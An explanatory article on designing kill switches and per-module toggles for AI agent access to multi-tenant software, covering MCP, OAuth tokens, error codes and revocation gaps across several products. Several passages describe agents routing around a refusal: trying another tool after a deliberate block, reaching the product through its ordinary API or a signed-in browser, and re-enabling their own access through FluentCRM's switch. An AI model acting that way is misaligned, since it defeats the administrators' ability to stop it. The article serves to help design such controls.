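# Platform-wide kill switches for AI tool access and per-module toggles in multi-tenant software

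## Shared software and the access it gives AI agents

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software. It might look up a customer's balance, draft an invoice or file a receipt. Many business products now have a separate entry point for agents, called the agent interface, and each operation an agent can call through it is a tool. A kill switch stops a whole class of this access at once, usually in an emergency. A module is a separable part of the product, such as billing or payroll, and a toggle is an everyday on/off setting for one module or one tool. The effect of either control depends on how the software separates its customers from one another and how an agent connects to it.

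### Tenants, operators and administrators

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, 500 companies use the same accounting product. The product has four modules (billing, payments, payroll and document storage) and an agent interface that covers all of them. The bookkeeper at one of these companies, a furniture wholesaler, has connected an AI assistant to the product. Every Monday, the assistant sends reminders to customers with overdue invoices.

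Each of the 500 companies is a tenant. Microsoft's *Architect multitenant solutions on Azure* distinguishes tenants from users: all the users from one company form a single tenant. The tenants' data stay apart, but the tenants run on common machinery. Microsoft adds that multitenancy means sharing at least some components, not necessarily all of them. (In Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service, "tenant" has a different meaning: a single directory.)

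The operator is whoever runs the installation, usually the vendor. A customer that hosts the software itself is its own operator. A tenant administrator manages settings for one tenant only; at the wholesaler, this is the finance director. Tenant administrators often decide whether agents can have access. At the finance platform Atlar, an owner or administrator has to turn on a policy that is off by default before anyone in the organisation can connect an agent. In NetSuite, Oracle's accounting and business suite, no user has agent access until an administrator grants it to that user's role, according to Oracle's *Associated Risks, Controls, and Mitigation Strategies*.

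A platform-wide switch covers all 500 tenants, and an organisation-wide switch covers one. Products often call both a "kill switch", which can lead people to choose one that is too broad or too narrow. If the wholesaler's assistant starts sending reminders to customers who have already paid, an organisation-wide switch is enough to stop it. A platform-wide switch would also stop the agents of 499 companies that had no problem.

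Suppose instead that a fault in the shared agent interface lets one tenant's agents read another tenant's invoices. The finance director can switch off agents only for the wholesaler's own users, so only the operator can stop other companies' agents from reading the wholesaler's invoices.

### One connection, step by step

The agent interface in this example is a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, and its main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the same announcement, Austin Parker of Honeycomb, a company whose software monitors other software, reports that agents now make nearly 20% of Honeycomb's monthly interactive queries.

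MCP handles permission through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise an application without giving it a password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) defines four roles. In the example, the bookkeeper is the "resource owner", who grants access, and the assistant is the "client". The MCP server is the "resource server", which holds what the client is trying to access. An "authorization server" signs the bookkeeper in and issues credentials. It may be part of the accounting product or a separate service.

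Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) lays down the order of events up to the first successful request. Someone could stop the assistant at any of these points:

1. The assistant sends the MCP server a request with no credential. The server answers with error 401, "unauthorized", and the address of a document that names the authorization server. The operator could end matters here by taking the MCP server offline.

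2. The assistant identifies itself to the authorization server, for instance with a web address where its maker publishes its details. The authorization server could turn away one maker's assistant here and still admit the others.

3. A browser window opens. The bookkeeper signs in and approves a set of permissions, which OAuth calls scopes. The authorization server could refuse the sign-in, for one person or for the whole tenant.

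4. The browser hands the assistant a temporary code, and the assistant exchanges it for an access token. It may also get a refresh token, if the authorization server chooses to issue one. The access token goes to the MCP server with every request. The refresh token goes only to the authorization server, to obtain the next access token. Here the authorization server could decline to issue tokens, or later decline to renew them.

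5. The assistant requests the list of tools and receives their names, descriptions and input formats. The server could leave some tools out, or return an empty list.

6. The language model picks a tool, say "send reminder", and the assistant calls it with the customer's number and the access token. The MCP server checks the token and could refuse the call.

These places differ in what they stop. The first four steps set up the connection, apart from the renewals in step 4, so refusing new sign-ins does not affect the connection that the bookkeeper made last month. Refusing renewals stops that connection only when its current access token expires. The check in step 6 applies to every action.

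An assistant can keep calling a tool after step 5 removes it from the list, and the call will work unless the server also refuses it in step 6. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server tells clients how long they may treat the list as fresh, and the published example allows five minutes. A server should also announce changes, but only to clients that have subscribed to the announcements.

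In older versions of MCP, an operator could also cut off the session that tied a client's requests together. The July 2026 revision removed sessions, so each request now stands alone (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). The revision also puts the tool's name in a request header, which intermediate machines can read without opening the message. A gateway, a server that relays agents' requests, can therefore refuse calls to a particular tool.

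Not every connection follows this route. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and a server that runs on the user's own computer normally reads its credentials from that computer's settings. Such a connection may have no browser window or consent screen, which leaves fewer places to stop it. Even when a connection uses OAuth, an administrator may give consent instead of the user. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, has a private beta in which a customer's administrator approves an assistant centrally and users no longer see Atlassian's consent screen. The customer's identity provider, the service that signs its staff in, then handles the approval.

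### Looked-up and self-contained tokens

When the call in step 6 arrives, the MCP server has to check whether the access token is valid. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two designs. In one, the token is a handle, a string that refers to a record at the authorization server, and the receiving server has to fetch that record every time a client presents the token. *OAuth Introspection* (Richer, 2015) specifies a standard form for this lookup, which returns whether the token is still active and which rights it carries.

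The other design uses a self-contained token, which carries its permissions and expiry time under a digital signature. The server can check all three without contacting another system.

The way an MCP server checks tokens greatly affects how quickly an agent can be stopped. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant receives a 60-minute token at 9:00, and the finance director withdraws its access at the authorization server at 9:05. If the MCP server looks tokens up, the assistant's next call fails. If the token is self-contained, withdrawing access doesn't change it, so calls keep succeeding until it expires at 10:00. The assistant then asks for a new token, and the authorization server refuses. If many connections used self-contained 60-minute tokens that began at evenly spread times, half of them would still work 30 minutes after their access was withdrawn.

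Designers accept this delay because permission lookups are resource-intensive. Hardt and colleagues contrast OAuth with the traditional arrangement, in which every server works out on every call what the client may do. This requires either copying the rules to all the servers or querying a central server each time. OAuth allows a system to evaluate the rules once, when it creates the token, which avoids the repeated work but also causes the delay.

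Short-lived tokens are the usual compromise, and Lodderstedt and colleagues list them as an option. A five-minute token limits the delay in cutting off access to five minutes but requires twelve renewals an hour.

The MCP server can still refuse a valid self-contained token by checking a setting on each call, such as whether the tenant allows agents. This brings back a little of the per-call checking that OAuth made unnecessary, and changes to the setting take time to reach every server. But it is probably the most direct way to build a kill switch for self-contained tokens. It also blocks the token without revoking it, so the token can work again once the setting is changed back.

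### Why agents are harder to stop than ordinary integrations

Companies connected accounting software to banks and web shops long before AI agents existed. Software could also keep its access while the user was away, as the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, points out, but the foundation expects agents to make such access more common.

Part of the risk is that agents take irreversible actions at machine speed, as Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity*. But a script that copies paid invoices to a bank every night is just as fast. Its programmer fixed its calls in advance, so anyone who reads the code knows what it will do next. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, write that an agent differs because it decides what to do while running, from text that mixes instructions with material it has just read. At one call a second, an agent could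 make 3,300 calls in the 55 minutes left on the token in the example, and nobody could list them beforehand.

An agent may also try to get around a refusal. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients pass the error from a failed tool call back to the language model, so that the model can adjust and retry. This helps when the error is a mistyped date, but after a deliberate refusal the agent may well try another tool that has the same effect.

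The second difficulty is that an agent can act under a user's identity. NetSuite's agent tools run with the permissions of the user who connected the agent. Workato's *QuickBooks Online Billing and AR MCP server* offers the same arrangement for QuickBooks, Intuit's accounting product. If the wholesaler can stop the assistant only by suspending the bookkeeper's account, the bookkeeper has to stop working too.

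Shared keys are worse in this respect because cancelling one cuts off every program that uses it. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, and only 21.9% give agents their own identities. Most of the rest presumably let agents inherit a person's credentials, the other practice named in the same passage.

With OAuth, an AI assistant holds its own token, separate from the user's password and browser login. A product that records which tokens belong to agents can therefore block those tokens without blocking the user. NetSuite also restricts the roles an agent can use. According to Oracle's *Required Features and Permissions*, nobody can run its agent connection from an administrator role or any other role with full permissions.

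A single sign-in can give an agent access to many tools. Intuit's *QuickBooks Online MCP Server* has 145, which can create, read, update and delete 29 types of record and produce 11 financial reports. Otsuka and colleagues criticise MCP for having no per-tool authentication. They write that once an agent has signed in to a server, it implicitly has access to every tool there.

Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no separate sign-in for each tool. It requires servers to have proper access controls, and it allows a server to list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. A server can also answer a call with error 403, "forbidden", when the token lacks the necessary scope. But whether each tool has its own check depends on the server's developer, and OAuth is little help with the details because it defines no scopes of its own. If an accounting product has a single scope called "agent access",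 an assistant that a bookkeeper connected to send reminders can also reach payroll, provided the bookkeeper can.

### Four questions for any switch

Suppose the finance director turns agent access off while the bookkeeper's assistant is halfway through forty reminders. The switch could stop every tool, only the tools that change data, or only those in the billing module. It could apply to the bookkeeper's assistant, every agent at the wholesaler, or the agents of all 500 tenants. Its design also determines whether the bookkeeper can still log in and finish the reminders by hand.

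How soon it stops depends partly on the kind of token, as the 55 minutes above show. In an emergency, people can easily forget to ask what survives. The bookkeeper's consent and the refresh token may still exist and be usable when someone turns access back on. Reminders may already be in a queue. Zhou and Zhang warn that delayed operations can outlast their approvals, and that when one agent hands part of a task to another, the second can carry on after the first has changed its plan.

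## Switching off the whole agent interface

The broadest switch turns off the agent interface and every tool behind it. Vendors can build it in three main ways. The software can start without the interface, so that nothing exists at its web address; it can keep the address but refuse every request; or it can accept requests but offer no tools. Any of these should stop the wholesaler's assistant from sending reminders, but they differ in who can operate them, whether the software has to restart, and what the assistant does next.

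### Removing the address at startup

Web software uses routes to link each address it serves to a piece of code. If the software does not create ("mount") the agent interface's routes when it starts, an agent's request reaches no code, and the agent normally receives a 404 "not found" error.

The operator usually switches off the whole agent interface through an environment variable, a setting outside the product that a program reads when it starts. Directus, a product for managing databases and their content, has one for its built-in AI assistant. According to Directus' *AI*, when the operator sets AI_ENABLED to false, the software does not mount the assistant's routes and hides its sidebar from all users. JFrog's *Disable MCP Server* describes the same method for an MCP server. After a settings change and a restart, every request gets a 404, whereas requests with revoked tokens get a 401.

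This method is thorough because a faulty permission check cannot let a request through if no code is there to receive it. But it requires a restart, which may also interrupt the bookkeepers if the agent interface runs in the same process as the rest of the accounting product. Only people with access to the deployment settings can use this method, and that may exclude the customer. On Directus' Enterprise Cloud, customers change these variables through the company's Customer Success team, so in an emergency they would have to wait for that team to act.

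A 404 can also lead an agent to try another route. MCP's first version, from 2024, carried messages over the web differently, and a server that supports old clients has to offer the old route alongside the new one. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, a client that supports both should try the old one after a 404 that contains no MCP error message. The switch therefore has to close both routes, because if the operator removes only the new one, such a 404 directs these clients to the old one, which is still open.

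### Refusing each request at the entrance

The second method leaves the routes in place and checks a setting before handling each request. The setting can be stored in a database, so an administrator can change it on a settings page without restarting anything.

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, leaves its MCP servers off until a customer's administrator enables them. Until then, clients cannot connect "even with correct authentication", according to Salesforce's *Activate MCP Servers*. The analytics product Omni leaves MCP access on by default, but each organisation's administrator can turn it off. Omni's *AI MCP Server settings* states that new authorisation requests then get a 403 "forbidden" error and existing connections can no longer call tools.

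Omni's check on new authorisations lets users learn sooner that their organisation has switched agents off. A server can apply a platform-wide switch without knowing who is calling, but it has to read the token before applying an organisation-wide switch, because the token identifies the tenant. Suppose the wholesaler has switched agents off and the assistant's token has expired. The server rejects the token with a 401 before checking the wholesaler's setting, so the bookkeeper signs in again and only then discovers that agents are off. If the authorization server also checks the setting, the bookkeeper finds out at the start.

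### How agents react to each answer

The error code matters because the agent's software uses it to choose its next step. Anthropic documents how two of its products, the Claude assistant and the programming agent Claude Code, react to error codes. The table compares these reactions with the meaning MCP gives each response.

| Answer from the server | Meaning in MCP | Documented reaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
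| 404 without an MCP error message | No current MCP server at this address | Claude Code does not retry a first connection |
| 401 | Token missing, invalid or expired | Claude asks the user to sign in, then repeats the call |
| 403 marked "insufficient_scope" | Token lacks a permission | Claude asks the user for consent again, then repeats the call |
| Any other 403 | Refused | Claude treats the error as final |
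| 500 to 599, such as 503 | Fault in the server | Claude Code retries |
| Success code with a tool error inside | The tool ran into a problem | Claude gives the text to the language model, which carries on |
| Protocol error −32602 | Unknown tool, among other faults | Clients may pass the error to the model |
| Empty tool list | No tools on offer | Claude Code marks the server as having no tools |

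A 401 is a poor response for a kill switch to return. Anthropic's *Lazy authentication for MCP servers* explains that a 401 makes Claude pause, show a "Connect" button and repeat the call after sign-in. If the finance director has turned agents off, the bookkeeper can sign in and the call will still fail. Where the customer's organisation manages sign-in centrally, Claude obtains the new token without showing the bookkeeper a prompt.

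Some software may keep trying to connect after it is refused. In *MCP OAuth failures trigger repeated provider reinitialization / missing backoff*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports that it kept restarting its MCP connections after repeated 401 errors instead of waiting longer between attempts. This is one person's report about one product. But if a platform-wide switch returned 401 to the agents of 500 tenants, even clients that handle the error correctly would send their users to the sign-in page at about the same time.

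A 503 has a different drawback, because it signals a temporary fault. An operator may also produce one unintentionally by stopping an MCP server that sits behind a proxy. When a connection drops, Claude Code tries to reconnect five times, with delays that start at one second and double each time, for a total wait of about half a minute. Anthropic adds that in unsupervised runs, Claude Code then keeps trying in the background for up to about half an hour, and the tools return as soon as an attempt succeeds. This is convenient after a brief outage, but after a suspected data leak the operator may not want unattended agents to resume automatically when the server is back.

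A plain 403 is probably the best response to a deliberate stop. It fits MCP's definitions, since the token is still valid but the permission is gone. The server should not mark it "insufficient_scope", because Claude would then ask the bookkeeper to approve permissions that would not restore access.

The server also has to make this check before it runs a tool's own code. Anthropic warns that anything the tool's code returns is sent inside a successful response. Claude then passes the message "agents are switched off" to the language model as the result of the call, which leaves the next step to the model.

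A refusal can still include an explanation. Claude Code shows a server's error text in its server list and, by default, also gives the connection error to the model so that the model can report it. A message such as "Your administrator has switched off agent access" would save the bookkeeper a call to technical support.

Other clients may not react as Claude does. In *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, a developer on OpenAI's forum points out that OpenAI's instructions and the MCP specification differ on how a server should request further permissions. A vendor would therefore have to test its switch with the main clients its customers use.

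### Staying reachable with no tools

MCP allows a server to return an empty list of tools, and FluentCRM uses this for its kill switch. FluentCRM is an add-on for the website software WordPress that manages contacts and email campaigns. It typically offers agents 25 tools through a companion add-on, FluentHub. When an administrator turns the switch off, FluentCRM stops reporting its tools to FluentHub. The MCP address then "stays reachable but advertises nothing", according to FluentCRM's *Toggle MCP Tools*. The change applies from the next request without a restart, because FluentCRM checks the setting whenever it registers its tools.

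FluentCRM's user guide, *MCP for AI Agents*, says instead that the address "stops responding to MCP requests immediately". The developer page is more likely to be right, since it explains the mechanism. The difference matters when investigating a broken connection, because a server that has stopped responding produces an error, while one with an empty tool list appears connected, and users may mistake the missing tools for a fault.

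FluentCRM's setting also handles mistakes sensibly. Among text values, only "yes", "true" and "1" turn access on, so a typing error turns it off, although the word "on" does too.

An assistant can still call a tool that is no longer listed, so the switch must also disable the tools themselves. FluentCRM does not register its tools while the switch is off, so a call to one should fail with the "unknown tool" error.

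An assistant could show all 25 tools for hours after an administrator had switched them off. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) lets a client keep using an expired tool list if it fails to fetch a new one, and Claude Code does so. Claude Code also keeps a connection open to receive notices of changes, but Anthropic states that if this connection closes and reopens five times within an hour, Claude Code waits about six hours before reopening it again. Cursor users complain in *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session* that the editor does not act on these notices during a session.

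An empty list works better than an error here because it is a valid response and replaces the old list of tools, whereas an error leaves the old list in place. A product could use both methods, returning an empty list when an agent requests the tool list and a plain 403 when it calls a tool.

Shared copies of the list are another hazard. A server labels each list "public" or "private", and a gateway may store a public list and give it to any user. Before a product has an organisation-wide switch, its list may well be the same for all 500 tenants, so "public" is a reasonable label. Once the wholesaler can switch agents off, the lists can differ, and a gateway could give the wholesaler's empty list to a company that wants its agents to work, or give the wholesaler the full one. The developers therefore have to change the label to "private" when they add the switch. According to Model Context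 Protocol's *Caching hints*, MCP's official Python software kit already defaults to "private" and a freshness period of zero.

### Two levels of permission

Directus puts its MCP server under two controls. The operator sets an environment variable, MCP_ENABLED, which decides whether a project's administrator may turn MCP on at all. The administrator then has a toggle on the project's settings page. As Directus' *MCP* specifies, the interface works only if both are on:

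- If the operator allows MCP and the administrator has turned it on, agents can connect.
- If the operator allows MCP and the administrator has left it off, agents cannot connect. This is the state of a new installation, because the variable starts as "true" and the toggle starts as off.
- If the operator forbids MCP, agents cannot connect, whatever the administrator has chosen.

Directus applies the same logic to sign-in through OAuth. It says the variables control what the installation allows, and the project settings control what each project allows. Changing the variables requires a restart, but using the project's toggle does not appear to. An Enterprise Cloud customer can therefore use the toggle in an emergency without waiting for Customer Success.

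WordPress VIP, a hosting service for large websites, has a similar arrangement inside a single customer's account. *Activate and configure Secure MCP* explains that an organisation's administrator must activate a "Global MCP" setting before the administrators of individual applications can choose groups of tools for those applications.

When the vendor and the tenant each have a switch, agents should have access only if both switches are on, because each side may know of a risk that the other doesn't. The vendor may discover that the agent interface leaks data between tenants. If a tenant's "on" could override the vendor's "off", the leak would continue at the companies that use agents. A tenant's finance director may have promised an auditor that no AI system can read the payroll. If the vendor's "on" could override the director's "off", a routine update by the vendor could break that promise.

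### Stopping 500 tenants at once

Suppose 300 of the 500 companies in the example have switched agents on when the vendor finds such a leak. If the product has only tenant settings, the vendor's staff could write a script that turns all 300 off, but the script may fail partway through. An administrator who notices that agents have stopped working may turn them on again. A company that signs up during the emergency gets the normal default, which may be "on". After fixing the leak, the vendor needs a record of which 300 companies to restore, or it may open access for some of the 200 that never wanted it.

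A separate platform-wide setting avoids all of this. The server checks it before reading the token or the tenant's own setting, and tenant administrators cannot change it. Because it does not overwrite the tenants' settings, turning the interface back on restores access for the same 300 companies, except any that changed their own setting in the meantime.

The setting also has to cover every way agents can connect. A vendor may run separate servers for Europe and the United States, or still support the 2024 version of MCP. Directus' variable covers only one installation. A vendor with a separate installation for each of its 500 customers would have to change the variable and restart the software 500 times, so it would need a tool to do this for all of them, or a central setting that every installation checks.

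### What customers lack without an organisation-wide switch

Port, which makes an internal portal for software developers, has no way to turn its MCP server off completely for one organisation, according to Nahar's request on the company's public roadmap, *Ability to disable Port MCP per organization*. Some customers want to do this for security or compliance reasons, temporarily or for good. Others want to decide when their developers start using MCP, but have to rely on each developer to remove the connection from their own computer.

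That is a weak control, because at a company with 200 developers, one forgotten laptop can keep access open. Removing the connection also may not cancel the credential. Anthropic notes that when a user removes a server from Claude Code, the program deletes its own copy of the tokens but does not revoke them at the authorization server. Port's read-only mode is similarly weak in the setup Port publishes for Cursor, because it is a line in each user's own configuration file.

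The customer could block Port's address on its office network, but this would not stop assistants that run elsewhere. Claude, for example, connects to servers like Port's from Anthropic's machines. Port could not remove the address for just one customer, because all its customers in a region share it. To cut off one customer, Port would have to check which organisation each request came from.

Nahar asks for such a toggle in the organisation's settings, which would make Port reject the organisation's requests. It should also cover other companies' tools that agents reach through Port. Developers' existing connections should work unchanged when an administrator restores access, so the switch should block credentials rather than revoke them. Nahar would also accept a partial version that leaves only Port's own AI agents available, and mentions that someone had already made a similar request.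 Two requests don't show how many customers want a switch, but they do show that some consider instructions to individual users no substitute for one.

### Routes that stay open

Switching off the MCP server does not necessarily stop agents from using the product. Most business software also has an ordinary API for conventional programs, such as a script that copies paid invoices to a bank. An agent that can send its own web requests, as many programming agents can, may be able to use that API.

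Whether an agent can still get in after MCP is switched off depends on its credential. Directus' OAuth tokens work only at the MCP address, so they are useless once that address closes. Users can also connect agents with a static token, a long-lived key that belongs to a user account. Directus' *Troubleshooting* tells users to test such a token on the ordinary API, so the token still works there when MCP is off, with all of that user's permissions. Directus recommends OAuth, but its OAuth routes are off until the operator enables them, so a default installation has only static tokens.

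Omni puts personal access tokens, which users create for their own programs, under a separate setting for API access. An administrator who wants to shut out every agent has to check both settings pages. Turning off the API would also stop the conventional programs that depend on it, which may be too disruptive if only one assistant has caused a problem.

A more awkward problem is that an agent may be able to turn its own access to FluentCRM back on. Agents can connect with an application password, which WordPress issues for use by a single program. The kill switch is part of FluentCRM's ordinary API, which also accepts these passwords, so an agent can operate the switch if its password belongs to someone allowed to manage FluentCRM's settings. The agent may even have read the password, since FluentCRM suggests that users paste the connection details, including credentials, into a conversation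 with their agent and let it do the setup. An administrator should therefore revoke the agent's password as well as use the switch. A safer design would prevent any credential held by an agent from operating the switch.

A product can also give agents more than one way to connect. FluentHub offers a single address for several add-ons from the same company, and FluentCRM's switch removes only FluentCRM's tools from that address. In Directus, MCP_ENABLED controls outside agents and AI_ENABLED controls the built-in assistant, so an operator who wants no AI access has to set both to false. Users of older Directus versions can run a separate MCP server on their own computers. That server presumably reaches Directus through the ordinary API, in which case MCP_ENABLED would not affect it.

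Agents that operate a web browser are the hardest to shut out. Claude Code has built-in tools for controlling Chrome and, if the user enables them, the whole computer. If the accounting product blocks the bookkeeper's assistant at the MCP server, an assistant with such tools could still open the invoice page in the browser where the bookkeeper is already signed in and click "send reminder". The product would receive the same requests as when the bookkeeper clicks. The vendor could end that browser session, but this would lock out the bookkeeper too.

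## Whether sign-in is blocked and what happens to existing connections

A bookkeeper's AI assistant has its own tokens, so a switch can stop the assistant without locking out the bookkeeper. The switch also has to handle agents that connected earlier, because they can keep working without signing in again.

### Three kinds of sign-in

The bookkeeper logs in to the accounting product every morning to work in it by hand, and signed in separately, once, to authorise the assistant. The finance director logs in to reach the settings page with the switch.

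When an agent misbehaves, the switch should refuse new agents but still let the bookkeeper and the finance director log in. The bookkeeper can then finish the reminders by hand and check which customers the assistant has already written to, and the finance director can turn agents back on later. People may log in and authorise agents through the same page, so taking down that page would prevent both. The switch should instead refuse the authorisation request, which identifies the assistant and lists the permissions it would receive.

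GitHub has a much broader emergency control. According to GitHub's *Locking down single sign-on in your enterprise*, a customer can block single sign-on (login through its identity provider) for everyone except its top administrators, the "enterprise owners". If the customer manages its staff's GitHub accounts, the staff cannot sign in at all. If they use personal accounts, they can still log in to GitHub, but they cannot open the customer's protected material or authorise tokens for it. GitHub also ends every current single sign-on session, so even the owners have to sign in again. This makes sense when nobody knows which accounts an intruder controls, but it would be excessive for an assistant that sends reminders to the wrong customers.

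The lockdown can also lock out the person who starts it. A customer can let someone who isn't an owner manage single sign-on, and GitHub warns that this person can turn the lockdown on and then, in many set-ups, be unable to sign in to turn it off. A safer design would first check that someone who can turn the lockdown off will still be able to sign in. Microsoft advises customers of its sign-in service to keep emergency administrator accounts, at least one of which should use a different form of multifactor authentication from the ordinary accounts, so that one broken sign-in method doesn't lock everybody out.

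At MintMCP, whose gateway relays agents' requests to other software, administrators can still log in, read the audit logs and change the configuration while the kill switch is on. Aspire, a finance platform for businesses, gives them less access, according to its *Guide to Managing MCP Access for Your Team*. Audit logs stay available, and administrators see a banner showing who switched MCP off and on what date, next to an "Enable" button. But the pages for managing connections and tool permissions disappear until someone presses that button.

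Braze, which sells marketing software, has a similar gap. According to its *Manage OAuth settings*, the list of approved assistants is unavailable while MCP access is off. If one company's assistant caused the problem, an administrator should therefore remove it from the list before turning MCP off. Otherwise, users could reconnect the faulty assistant when access is turned back on, before the administrator removes it.

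### When someone has taken over the account

Leaving the bookkeeper's login active is dangerous if a thief has the password. The thief can read invoices in a browser and can authorise their own agent once the wholesaler allows agents again. In this case the administrator should suspend the login too, until the bookkeeper has confirmed their identity and chosen a new password.

Changing a user's password may not disconnect an attacker's agent. Microsoft's *Detect and Remediate Illicit Consent Grants* describes attacks that trick a user into approving a malicious application. The application then has its own access to the user's data, which remains even after a password reset or a new multifactor authentication requirement. An administrator has to withdraw the application's permission. Disabling the user's sign-in also cuts the application off, but Microsoft offers this only as a short-term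 remedy because the user cannot work in the meantime.

In other products, removing the person may not stop the agent. Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* covers agents that connect to Elastic's search software. If a customer removes a user from its identity provider, Elastic does not automatically revoke that user's connections. With such a product, a bookkeeper's assistant could keep running after the bookkeeper resigned and left, unless an administrator revoked its connection by hand.

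In JFrog, an administrator can revoke one user's MCP tokens, but the user can then authorise an agent again, and JFrog has no way to block one user from a single integration. To keep the user's agents out, the administrator has to disable or remove the user, who then can't use JFrog either. Braze avoids this with a separate "Use MCP Server" permission that is set for each user, and Aspire has a per-user MCP toggle.

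*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard request that an outside system, such as the customer's identity provider, could send to an authorization server when a user is compromised. The server would have to revoke all of the user's refresh tokens and make the user sign in again before it issued new ones. It should also invalidate the access tokens, but this is optional because it may not be technically feasible. Requiring a new sign-in keeps out a thief who has only a token, but one who also knows the password may be able to sign in, so the password has to change first.

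Users can sometimes revoke access themselves. GitHub (2026) announced in June that owners could revoke all of a single user's credentials, and that many users could revoke all of their own in one action. With a similar feature, a bookkeeper who lost a laptop could revoke access without first reaching the finance director.

### Four ways to cut off a connection

A product can refuse new authorisations, block existing tokens, revoke access tokens or revoke refresh tokens, but each action leaves a gap on its own. A blocked token can work again later, unlike a revoked one.

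The table shows the gaps for the bookkeeper's assistant. The assistant receives a 60-minute access token and a refresh token at 9:00, and the finance director acts at 9:05. The MCP server looks up every token it receives.

| Only action at 9:05 | Assistant's call at 9:06 | Assistant's call at 10:06 | A new agent at 10:06 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse new authorisations | Works | Works, if the authorization server still renews tokens | Cannot connect |
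| Block existing tokens | Fails | Fails until someone lifts the block | Can connect, and works unless the block covers new tokens |
| Revoke access tokens | Fails, then works after a renewal | Works | Works |
| Revoke refresh tokens | Works | Fails | Works |

Refusing new authorisations has the least effect on an agent that is already connected. In Braze, an administrator can remove an assistant from the approved list or block the address to which the browser returns after sign-in, but neither action ends existing sessions. A connection could presumably last as long as Braze keeps renewing its tokens. Microsoft's sign-in service has a stronger control, described in *Deactivate an app registration*. A deactivated application receives no new access tokens, although those it already has remain valid until they expire.

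A block works better, but its effect depends on what it applies to. If the MCP server blocked individual access tokens, the assistant could use its refresh token to get a new one that was not blocked. The block should therefore apply to the connection, the user or the whole tenant. *Clients and sessions*, from the gateway company Speakeasy, describes a "killswitch" that stops a person from calling tools without ending that person's sessions. Revoking a session is a separate action that neither creates nor lifts a killswitch, so an administrator may have to do both.

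Revoking only the access token hardly interrupts an agent. The next call fails with a 401, the assistant's software uses the refresh token to get a new access token, and work resumes, possibly within a second and without the bookkeeper noticing. The OAuth standard for revocation (Lodderstedt et al.) permits this, because a server asked to revoke an access token "may" also revoke the refresh token but doesn't have to.

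The standard is stricter about revoking refresh tokens. A server has to support it, and when it revokes a refresh token, it "should" also invalidate the access tokens that came from the same approval, if it can. A product that can revoke only one kind of token should therefore revoke refresh tokens. But Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the standard to let an application give up its own tokens, for instance when a user uninstalls it, and they state that it is not generally meant as a defence against stolen tokens. A vendor that wants a switch for administrators has to build one on top of the standard.

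Revoking only refresh tokens does not immediately cut off an attacker who already has an access token. According to *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), a guide from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, Microsoft 365 access tokens cannot be revoked and expire after an hour by default. To block access during that period, Microsoft tells customers to make sure their applications end their own sessions and stop accepting access tokens that are still valid.

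A product that revokes both kinds of token still lets users reconnect unless it also refuses new authorisations. Whether this is a flaw depends on the cause of the emergency. If someone stole the assistant's tokens, the stolen tokens no longer work, and the bookkeeper can sign in again and resume work in minutes. If the assistant itself is faulty, the bookkeeper may reconnect it and start it again.

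### How products combine them

Controls labelled "off", "disable" or "revoke" have different effects in different products. For example, Superhuman says its editor, Superhuman Docs, blocks tokens when an administrator restricts MCP. The workspace software Notion has two commands with similar purposes. *Revoke an MCP client connection* covers one member's connection through one assistant, and *Deny or restore enterprise-managed MCP client access* covers all of a member's access where the customer manages connections centrally.

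In the table, a "client" is an assistant's registration with the product, which many users may share.

| Product and control | Existing connections | Can users reconnect meanwhile? | How access returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Braze: MCP access off | End for good | No | Administrator turns it on, users sign in again |
| Braze: revoke all MCP tokens | End for good | Yes, at once | Users sign in again |
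| Superhuman Docs: MCP allowed for no members | Stop working | No | Old connections work again when the restriction ends |
| JFrog: service off | Receive a 404 | No | Operator turns it on; unexpired tokens presumably work again |
| JFrog: integration deleted | End for good | Yes, after setting up MCP again | Users set up MCP again |
| Aspire: MCP off | End, but perhaps not for good | No | Aspire's guide gives two answers |
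| Notion: revoke a connection | Ends for good | Yes, if the workspace's rules allow it | User connects again |
| Notion: deny a member | End for good | Not through centrally managed sign-in | Administrator allows the member, who connects again |
| Elastic: revoke a connection | Ends for good | Yes | User connects again |
| Elastic: revoke a client | End for good | Only through another client | Administrator creates a new client |

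Braze's off switch revokes existing tokens and refuses new ones. Its revoke button revokes existing tokens but still allows new ones, and Braze recommends it for a token that someone may have leaked or misused. If the finance director pressed this button because of the wrongly addressed reminders, the bookkeeper might see a prompt to reconnect, then sign in and restart the same reminders a minute later. Revoking tokens with the button also takes a few minutes at a company with many connections. If the process fails partway, some tokens may already be invalid, and Braze tells administrators to contact its support staff before trying again.

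The same Braze settings page has a third switch, for partner applications. Turning it off disconnects every partner application immediately, but the existing connections work again when an administrator turns it back on. An administrator who has used the MCP switch might well expect this one to end connections permanently too. After a theft, an administrator who made that mistake would restore the thief's connection by turning the switch back on.

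Superhuman says that restricting access makes existing connections fail immediately, and that lifting the restriction restores them without any action by users. Tokens remain invalid after that only if an administrator has revoked them through the token management page or the administrators' API, or if users have withdrawn their own approval. Superhuman also lets administrators limit MCP to selected members, so they could reopen access for a few people first.

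Aspire's guide contradicts itself on whether existing connections return after MCP is disabled and re-enabled. Its main text says that "Disable MCP" revokes every connection and that users have to reconnect after an administrator enables it again. The questions and answers at the end say that "re-enabling restores previous connections". The main text is more likely to be right, because it fits the word "revoke" and gives the more specific instruction. If it is wrong, an administrator who re-enables MCP after a theft could restore the thief's access. It would be sensible to connect a test agent on a quiet day, switch MCP off and on, and see whether the agent still works.

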